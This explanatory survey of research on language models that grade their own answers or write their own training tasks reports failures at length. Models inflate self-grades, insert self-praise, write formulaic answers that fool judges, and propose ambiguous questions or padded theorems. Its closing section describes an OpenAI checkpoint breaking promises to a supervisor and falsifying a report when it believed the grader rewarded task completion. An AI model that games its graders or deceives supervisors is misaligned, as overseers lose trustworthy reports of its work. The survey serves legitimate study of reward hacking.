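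A panel of other models can supply the votes instead. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), rewarding answers that matched such a panel raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for rewarding agreement with the model's own majority and 5.5 for rewarding correct answers. On two other benchmarks, both kinds of vote slightly lowered accuracy. With a 7B model, the panel again did at least as well as the model's own majority on every benchmark. The reward is external because the model being trained cannot change the panel's answers, but wrong answers still earn it when the panel makes the same mistake. The paper did not test the panel with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on fresh responses as it changes. Models in other experiments collapsed under those conditions, which the paper left for future work.

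## Experiments: language models that grade their own work

Majority votes cannot score essays, advice and most other open-ended work, so developers sometimes have the model grade each answer instead. When the same model writes and grades the answers, its grading is likely to have the same weaknesses as its writing.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set the pattern for later work. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 sample evaluations that agreed with human rankings. They then ran two rounds of self-grading, each with four steps:

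1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and averages the grades.
4. Training pairs the highest-graded answer with the lowest and makes the first more likely relative to the second, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

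On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9 percent of comparisons before self-grading, 15.4 percent after one round and 20.4 percent after two. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found the same trend. The gain was therefore not due only to GPT-4's preferences, although the sample was small and the judges had designed the method.

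The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent over the two rounds. Before that, the human-based sample evaluations had raised agreement much more, from 65.1 to 78.7 percent.

Some of the improvement may have come from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. The average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Accuracy on GSM8K, which is graded against an answer key, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. Yuan and colleagues thought their prompts contained too little reasoning to help with such tasks, and they left open whether reward hacking could occur in their method.

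### Judges that stop discriminating

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to fix the length problem by preferring the shortest answer with a grade close to the best and rejecting the longest answer with a grade close to the worst. Suppose the best grade is 4.5, the worst is 2.5, and "close" means within 40 percent of the gap between them. The preferred answer is the shortest one graded at least 3.7, and the rejected answer is the longest one graded at most 3.3.

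"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" had a model answer prompts, judge its own answers, and act as a meta-judge, which compared two of the model's evaluations and picked the one it judged more accurate. These choices became training data for the judge. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent, with little change in answer length. Self-rewarding training with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5 percent.

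The meta-judge soon developed a bias toward higher grades. When two evaluations gave different grades, it preferred the one with the higher grade 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. The judge learned to grade more generously, and its average grade for answers by the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7. That model had not changed, so the increase was grade inflation.

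Inflated grades can still rank answers correctly. The judge agreed with GPT-4 on 55 to 59 percent of answer pairs in all four rounds, about the same as the untrained model's 56 percent. But as grades approach 5, ties become more common and improvements harder to detect. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and reported that its biases had hindered further progress.

The training signal can also fade because the answers become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports self-rewarding runs with Llama3.1-8B in which GPT-4o-mini scored the preferred and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold over the rounds. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so its updates shrink too. This can halt a self-grading loop even when the grades are sound, so it is a separate problem from reward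 hacking. To widen the gap, the researchers took rejected answers from the starting model whenever its worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. They also looked for better preferred answers from a temporary, further-trained copy. With similar computation, these changes raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 29.4 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for ordinary self-rewarding.

### When the grade is the reward

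In these methods, the grades decide which answers to imitate, but the model gets no direct reward for giving a high grade. Africa and Ting tested what happens when it does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

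The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its ROUGE score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and ROUGE were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting's lemma on tampering predicts this outcome.

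Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average outside score. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grades had no effect on reward. Both conditions used the same grading prompt, so the extra 0.37 came from letting the grade set the reward. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic, where right and wrong are clear.

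A model that grades its summary 0.75 when ROUGE gives 0.20, a gap of 0.55, is not necessarily overconfident, because a good summary can use different words from the reference. The difference in ROUGE scores between conditions, 0.05 versus 0.20, is better evidence that the self-graded model neglected the task, because both scores are on the same scale.

Mistral got 75 percent of arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. However, a correct answer in this condition earned reward only if it led to a higher grade, so Mistral may have kept its arithmetic ability because training didn't penalize correct answers.

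### Learning to convince the judge

A model can also raise its grades by changing its answers instead of its grading. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to above 90 percent, closely following that of a model trained on correct answers.

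When Rentschler and Roberts trained the model for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They then averaged the model's verdict with those of three other models, whose weights they froze. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns that most of the judges accepted.

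*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examined why extra judges help so little. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions in a format that kept its accuracy low by leaving little room for reasoning. It then judged its own answers and trained on its preferences. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's verdicts did not become inflated.

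Judges not used in the training also accepted a larger share of the model's wrong answers after it. The rate rose from 48 to 57 percent for a Llama judge and from 76 to 92 percent for a Gemma judge. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree unanimously still accepted 55 percent. The accepted answers were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic. They were also shorter than before, so padding does not explain why the judges accepted them.

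Zhou also derived a limit on how far the judge can overstate accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, so it overstates accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am,

which is at most 1 − a. With a starting accuracy of 0.21, the limit was 0.79 and the observed gap reached 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, its starting accuracy was 0.84, which limited the gap to 0.16, and the observed gap was 0.09. Self-grading therefore has the most room to mislead on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

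### Revision without training

Inflated grades can appear even when the model's weights don't change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both judge and author to revise 23 college application essays written by people. As judge, the model graded an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. As author, it then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran five times, and the researchers repeated the process while varying how much of the earlier drafts and feedback the model could see. Three people graded each version using the same criteria as the model, without seeing the earlier drafts.

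With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar grades. Over the revisions, the judge's grades rose well above the human grades, which fell at the last revision. Both sets of grades kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The human grades for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or later declined.

A second copy of the judge graded each essay without seeing the conversation history, and its grades stayed close to the human ones. This suggests that most of the inflation came from the conversation rather than from a general bias toward machine-written essays. The gap between the judge's grades and the human grades was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant,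 but 23 starting essays may have been too few to detect a smaller effect.

GPT-4 also graded its revisions more generously than people did, but people's grades rose in the later rounds too. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Two models are too few to establish that, and neither is close to today's best.

### Praise inside the answer

Models trained against a judge sometimes learn to add favourable comments about their own work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict what a computer terminal, website or other environment would show after an agent's action. A separate language model scored the predictions, so this was not strictly self-grading. The model in training began adding remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.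 These additions raised its score without making the predictions more accurate.

The developers made three changes. For some of the data, a program marked the prediction as a pass or a fail, and they combined this result with the judge's score in a ratio of one to nine. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so praise earned nothing in those cases. They also extracted the prediction from the response, so the judge did not receive the model's reasoning. The program's check is the strongest of these safeguards because wording cannot affect it.

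*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produced the same effect under controlled conditions by training models against judges with known biases. When the judge was biased toward self-praise, its score kept climbing after an unbiased score had levelled off or started to fall. The models did worse on benchmarks close to their training task, but some showed almost no decline on general ones such as Arena-Hard, so a developer who checked only a general benchmark could have missed the problem.

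Responses that claim to be correct can also remove the score differences that training needs. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge often gave full marks to every response to a prompt, so its scores could not separate good responses from bad. The researchers flagged 3,082 responses and regraded them with an instruction not to reward claims of correctness by themselves. In creative writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification signal inserted non-English tokens into stories.

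### Exploits that models fail to flag

One proposed safeguard is to ask the model whether its answer exploits a loophole. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with simulated regulations. For 32 of their 72 environments, they took real rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the corrections. A model in training read the rules and the scoring criteria, then wrote a plan, and a separate model simulated the outcome and scored it. The model in training rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes, though nobody had asked it to look for any.

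In one environment, a traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model recommended "hidden city" ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. It advised against linking a frequent flyer account to the booking and suggested taking only carry-on luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final stop.

When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. It did better when a plan contained explicit legal or ethical language, and often missed plans that relied on unclear procedures or on several rules interacting. Self-review would have let most of the exploits through, but it is unclear from the figure whether the model failed to detect them or detected them and rated them acceptable.

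### Where self-grading can work

Self-grading is most promising when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with 7 × 3 − 2. The player has to search for an expression that works, which can then be checked with simple arithmetic. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, with a fixed copy of the same model as judge. The judge saw only the proposed solution, without any explanation.

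Simonds and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for the judge. The model learned to exploit three of them. With the fourth and most explicit set, it improved by about 20 percent, similar to its improvement when a program checked the answers. The experiment shows that self-grading can replace such a verifier on this kind of task. However, the researchers used a verifier to find out which instructions worked, and a developer without one could have chosen a set that the model exploited.

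A judge is also more reliable if it solves the problem before considering the proposed answer. In Zhou's tests, a judge told to recompute the solution and compare accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 percent, even with the proposed answer in view. Using this procedure as the training reward prevented the inflation.

The method is only as reliable as the judge is at solving the problems. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Here the judge could solve about 93 percent of the problems when it had room to reason, which put the limit at about 7 percent. The limit would be high on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Like majority voting, the method also needs answers that can match exactly.

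Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained a judge on its own verdicts about which of two answers was better, combining current verdicts with past ones to make them more stable. Suppose the current verdicts slightly favour the first answer, at −0.2, but earlier labels favour the second, at +0.5. The sum is positive, so the second answer is treated as the better one in training. With Qwen3-8B, the average score on five outside benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 after reinforcement learning on labelled data. These benchmarks use fixed answers, so they do not test whether the judge would remain reliable if a model were trained to get favourable verdicts from it.

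Giving the judge outside information for a small share of its grades can be enough to stabilise training. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long run but included the correct answer in some of the judge's prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when 10 percent of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1 percent did. A model that writes persuasive nonsense loses reward whenever the judge can see the correct answer, and the model in this run apparently could not tell which problems those would be.

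Another option is to give self-grading only a minor role. In *StraTA* (2026), agents for household and shopping tasks earned most of their reward for the outcome and a small part for identifying their own mistaken steps. According to an independent check by GPT-5.5, the accuracy of these self-judgements rose from 72.6 to 90.1 percent over the first 50 training steps. GPT-5.5 is also a language model and could miss some of the same mistakes as the agent, but the outcome reward did not depend on either model's judgement.

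## Experiments: systems that write their own tasks

A model that grades its own answers still needs questions, and good questions are expensive to collect. Some developers therefore have a proposer write the questions that a solver answers. The two may be separate copies of the same starting model, or a single model given different instructions for each role. Because the proposer's reward depends on how the solver does, the system can raise its score by changing the questions as well as the answers.

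### From games to self-set goals

Programs have learned by playing against themselves since Arthur Samuel's work on checkers in the 1950s. In a board game, the rules determine who wins, and neither player can change them. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), by Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, introduced asymmetric self-play, in which one player sets tasks for the other. One agent does something, such as moving to a new place in a maze, and a second agent has to repeat or undo it. The first agent's reward increases with the extra time the second agent needs, so it gains most from tasks that it can do quickly and the second cannot. Practicing this way greatly sped up learning in a StarCraft task. OpenAI later used asymmetric self-play to train robots to handle objects, in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*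 (2021).

Sukhbaatar's task-setter showed that each task was possible by doing it first, but a language model can write a question that has no answer or several answers.

### Three rewards for difficulty

Ideally, a proposer would earn reward for how much the solver learned from each task. Oudeyer's curiosity system was designed to estimate this learning progress, but most language model systems use a simpler proxy, how difficult the task is for the current solver.

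In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes programming tasks and solves them, and Python supplies the correct answers. For writing a task, the model earns a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts at solving the task that succeed. The reward is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two copies of a model and had no answer key. The solver answers each question ten times, and p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer earns

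1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for repetition.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used a cruder rule for mathematics. The proposer receives a reward of 0 if the solver's answers are all the same or all different, and 1 otherwise.

These are the rewards each rule would give for ten attempts, leaving out the repetition penalty. The left column counts correct answers for Absolute Zero and answers matching the majority for the other two.

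| Answers out of 10 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say they want tasks of moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right only once.

### A question with two answers

Suppose R-Zero's proposer writes: "A bag holds three red and five blue balls. You draw two. What is the probability that both are red?" The answer is 9/64 if the first ball goes back in the bag and 3/28 if it doesn't, but the question doesn't specify which. A solver that gives each answer five times out of ten has p̂ = 0.5, so the proposer earns 1 − 2|0.5 − 0.5| = 1, the maximum. A clear question that the solver gets right nine times out of ten earns only 0.2.

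R-Zero keeps a question for training if between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match the majority answer, so it keeps this one. The solver then earns a reward for giving the majority answer. It may learn to prefer one reading of the question, but it doesn't learn anything about probability.

Huang and colleagues expected the filter to remove ambiguous questions, because very low agreement often means that a question is badly posed. The filter removes ambiguous questions that produce ten different answers, but not those that produce only two. They also justify the reward with a result from learning theory that the solver's distance from the best possible policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is its chance of success and β is a constant. This lower bound is largest at p = 0.5. But the best policy is defined by the reward in use. Under a majority vote, that policy always gives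 the winning answer, so the formula rates the bag question as highly as a good one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to images, similarly criticizes the reward for measuring how confused the solver is rather than whether the problem would improve the skill that the developers want.

### R-Zero's questions over several rounds

In each round, Huang and colleagues trained the proposer, had it write 8,000 questions, and trained the solver on those that passed the filter. They tested the solver on seven mathematics benchmarks and used Google's Gemini to estimate how often the majority answers were correct. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

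| Round | Average benchmark score | Majority answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

The early gains were real and carried over to other subjects. On SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate-level disciplines, the score rose from 20.9 to 27.6 percent in three rounds. Training the proposer also helped. A solver trained on an untrained proposer's questions averaged only 44.4 in mathematics, according to the *R-Zero* project page.

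The self-made labels got worse in every round, including rounds when the solver improved. A separate check with GPT-4o put label accuracy at 79, 69 and 63 percent for the first three rounds. Accuracy fell in both checks, though the figures differed. When one model played both roles, its labels were less accurate in every round, and its benchmark score peaked after the first round.

Wrong labels probably explain only part of the decline. A 0.6B model started getting worse after round one, when about 71 percent of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

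They also concluded that the questions had become harder, because the round-one solver agreed with GPT-4o on 59 percent of first-round questions but only 47 percent of third-round questions. Agreement would also fall if more of the questions had no clear answer.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 to 39.5 percent, as more questions had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or ambiguous definitions. Only 27.6 percent of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter were valid, so the filter was lowering the share of valid questions in the training data. This is probably because the solver tends to give the same answer each time to clear questions, which the filter then discards as too easy. The filter still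 seems useful in the early rounds, since R-Zero's mathematics average dropped from 49.1 to 47.4 when Huang and colleagues removed it.

To measure the harm from invalid questions, Li and colleagues trained the 4B model on two versions of a 1,273-question set. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 (40 percent) were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second. Training on the original version raised the model's score only from 46.2 to 46.5, while training on the repaired version raised it to 49.9.

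### The same question in different words

R-Zero's proposer also learned to repeat the same types of question. Three types made up 59.5 percent of a sample of 200 questions from the fifth round's training set.

The repetition penalty should have discouraged this. It groups questions with similar wording into clusters and subtracts each cluster's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. But changes in wording, notation or indexing put the same mathematical task into different clusters, and Li and colleagues found the most common type split across 22 of them. If 66 questions in a batch of 200 are of one type, each would lose 66/200 = 0.33 in a single cluster, but only 3/200 = 0.015 if they were spread evenly over 22.

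### How much the proposer contributes

A rise on an outside benchmark does not show that the self-written tasks caused it. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with nothing but a description of the topic, and ran some useful comparisons:

| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% |
| Reward only for correct answer format | 82.6% | 55.3% |
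| Majority vote, proposer never updated | 93.4% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote, proposer updated every 5 steps | 94.8% | 60.0% |

On the equations, 11 of the 16 points gained could have come from learning to present the answer properly. On multiplication, the votes made a large difference, but training the proposer made very little. The trained models' scores are also slightly inflated, because each is an average of the best test scores from three runs.

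The proposer did learn to write more complicated problems. By step 20 it had produced 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated 384/104 as about 3.69, truncated it to 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of its samples dropped the fraction, the majority vote would have rewarded the mistake.

### Checking tasks by running code

Absolute Zero does not have this problem because it gets its answers from Python. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. For the first two kinds of task, Python checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages, and gives the same output twice.

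After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, which it had not practised. Larger models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7 points at 3B, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. These results are strong evidence that self-set tasks can produce real improvement. However, a verifier may not always give the better result in a short run. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, Absolute Zero's mathematics average was 3.5 points below R-Zero's, although R-Zero had the advantage of practising mathematics.

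Checking tasks before they enter training may matter more than the choice of reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model in two roles, writing Python programs and predicting their output. They varied whether each role's reward used Python's output or the model's own answers, and whether a program had to run and give the same output twice before it entered training. Accuracy rose from 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent with this check, even when both rewards used the model's own answers, but fell below 1 percent without it, even when both used Python's output.

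Without the check, the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on an ordering that changes from run to run. As a result, even output recorded from Python itself was no longer a dependable answer. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language where every program gives one definite whole number. There, solvers rewarded for matching the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 53 percent without the check, but those rewarded for agreement fell to 38 percent or lower.

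When Pu and colleagues admitted 5 percent of the programs that failed the check, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. This damage was hard to see because validation accuracy held up until they admitted a much larger share, with a collapse visible at 40 percent. Running each program twice also lets some random programs through. A program that prints heads or tails at random would pass half the time, or one time in 16 if the check used five runs.

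### Theorems that are valid but useless

Checking a proof is a stricter test than running a program twice, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. But it does not test whether the theorem was worth proving, and a proposer can exploit that.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to prove as many of 3,323 Lean theorems as possible with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. For each target theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related theorem meant to be easier. The solver made eight attempts at each. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, but the reward was zero for theorems that the solver never proved or that were among the easiest 30 percent.

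When this was the proposer's only reward, it eventually began writing long conclusions made of many statements joined by "or". Over 80 percent of its theorems came to have this form, compared with under 10 percent of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. To prove "A or B or C", a solver needs to prove only one part, but it has to find out which. Adding alternatives may therefore make a theorem harder to prove without adding useful mathematics. Lean checked the solver's proofs without error, but the proposer still hacked its reward: the solver had far more provable theorems to train on, yet its success on the targets did not improve to match.

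To remedy this, Bailey and colleagues added a Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scored each theorem for clarity and relevance to its target. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward. With the Guide, the "or" statements stayed rare, and the estimated long-run share of targets proved was 67.1 percent, compared with 65.5 percent without it. This 1.6-point difference is small, given that the team treats differences below 1.1 points with caution.

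Giving the proposer a target seems to have mattered more. When the proposer wrote theorems without seeing a target and without the Guide, the solver did no better than one trained on the 3,323 theorems alone. Freezing the proposer kept it from degenerating, but the solver soon mastered the kind of theorems the frozen proposer wrote and ran out of useful practice. With both the targets and the Guide, the 7B model proved more theorems after 200 rounds than the 671B version of the same model did with four attempts at each theorem.

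The Guide still relied on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they read the proposer's theorems and noted what was wrong with them.

### Keeping tasks useful over long runs

Real problems can anchor self-set programming tasks in the same way. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) started from hard coding questions that ordinary training had failed to solve. The proposer wrote an easier version of each question, then a harder version of that one, to approach the original step by step. The share of LiveCodeBench problems solved within 20 attempts was 2.5 percent higher than with unguided self-play, and the model solved some of the original hard questions that no other method had solved.

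Li and colleagues tried to repair R-Zero without such targets. Their system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. If more than half of the solver's responses reject a question, the proposer earns a negative reward. A frozen copy of the starting model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the proposer earns nothing if any of them is the same task reworded. A question has a 0.9⁸ = 43 percent chance of passing if 10 percent of the batch is of its type, but only a 6 percent chance if 30 percent is.

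After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the starting model on mathematics, while R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. R-Quest's best score came in the last round. But its solver learned what counts as a valid question from examples labelled by a stronger model, and R-Quest keeps mixing in those examples to preserve that standard. In a longer run, the proposer might also find flawed questions that the solver fails to recognise as flawed, and it could still earn full reward for them.

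*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead adds a reward for questions to which several variants of the solver give different answers. But the question about the bag of balls could divide the variants' answers just as it divides a single solver's.

Even valid and varied tasks may stop improving the solver if they contain nothing new for it to learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue from a coding experiment in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that this is why many self-play systems level off quickly. They propose enlarging the model and its computing budget as training proceeds, and drawing new tasks from outside material. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), training after the solver has nothing left to learn from the tasks behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs.

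## Experiments: do trained models come to pursue the score itself?

The wireheading theorems assume an agent that pursues its score, but a trained model may have learned only a habit that happens to score well. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce a model that pursues reward.

### Turner's argument

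In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot was recognising rubbish and moving its arm, so training strengthens those computations. If the robot wasn't computing anything about the button, there is no button-seeking computation for training to strengthen.

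Turner argued that training for high reward need not eventually produce policies that seek reward, because it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals whose main aim is to pass on genes.

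Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require far more exploration than a real system can do. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner added that a robot might avoid pressing its own reward button if it could foresee that doing so would train it to care about buttons instead of rubbish. The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues keeps its utility function for the same reason.

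Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can do only one. Reward hacking alone does not meet this demanding standard. A model that writes a program to pass its tests by storing the expected answers has hacked its reward, but it may only have learned an unintended way to do such tasks.

### Replies to Turner

The essay started a long dispute. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on an online forum, records the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about whose target is meant. The learning algorithm searches for policies with high reward, but a policy it finds may or may not seek reward itself. Turner accepts that AIXI, which chooses actions by their predicted reward, would seek reward, but he denies that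 it is a good guide to trained networks.

Turner later withdrew one of his arguments, which was that a system will form other aims first because it has no knowledge of reward early in training. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore produce thoughts about reward from the start, and training can strengthen them if they help. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

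Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed describing a model's motivations only by how its outputs depend on its inputs and beliefs, without claiming to know its inner workings. Under this proposal, a reward-seeking motivation is a pattern of favouring whatever actions the model believes will lead to high reward. Researchers can therefore test for it by changing what the model believes about the scoring and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

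### Teaching a model that its grader and its users disagree

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals describing the grader's preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the trained model could not just copy the behaviour. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because capable models often treat such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, did so and submitted code in the users' preferred style.

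Teaching a model about the grader alone gave ambiguous results. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have concluded that users like the style too. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a style and reasoned that the leadership must want to comply. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues set two parties against each other. In one copy of the model, they taught that the grader prefers style f and the users prefer its opposite. In a second copy, they taught the reverse. The measure is

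gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the users prefer f).

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users, and about 0 if it ignores both. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made the code better.

The researchers first tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one copy to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the training had shifted it toward the users, but not enough to reverse that preference.

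The main experiment used four checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different stages, from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on two of the four main sets.

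Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the shares of trials in which the model broke its promise:

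| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

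The 87 percent figure is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks did not make the model more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. The same documents said that the company's leaders did not want honesty if it got in the way of the task, so the model's honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

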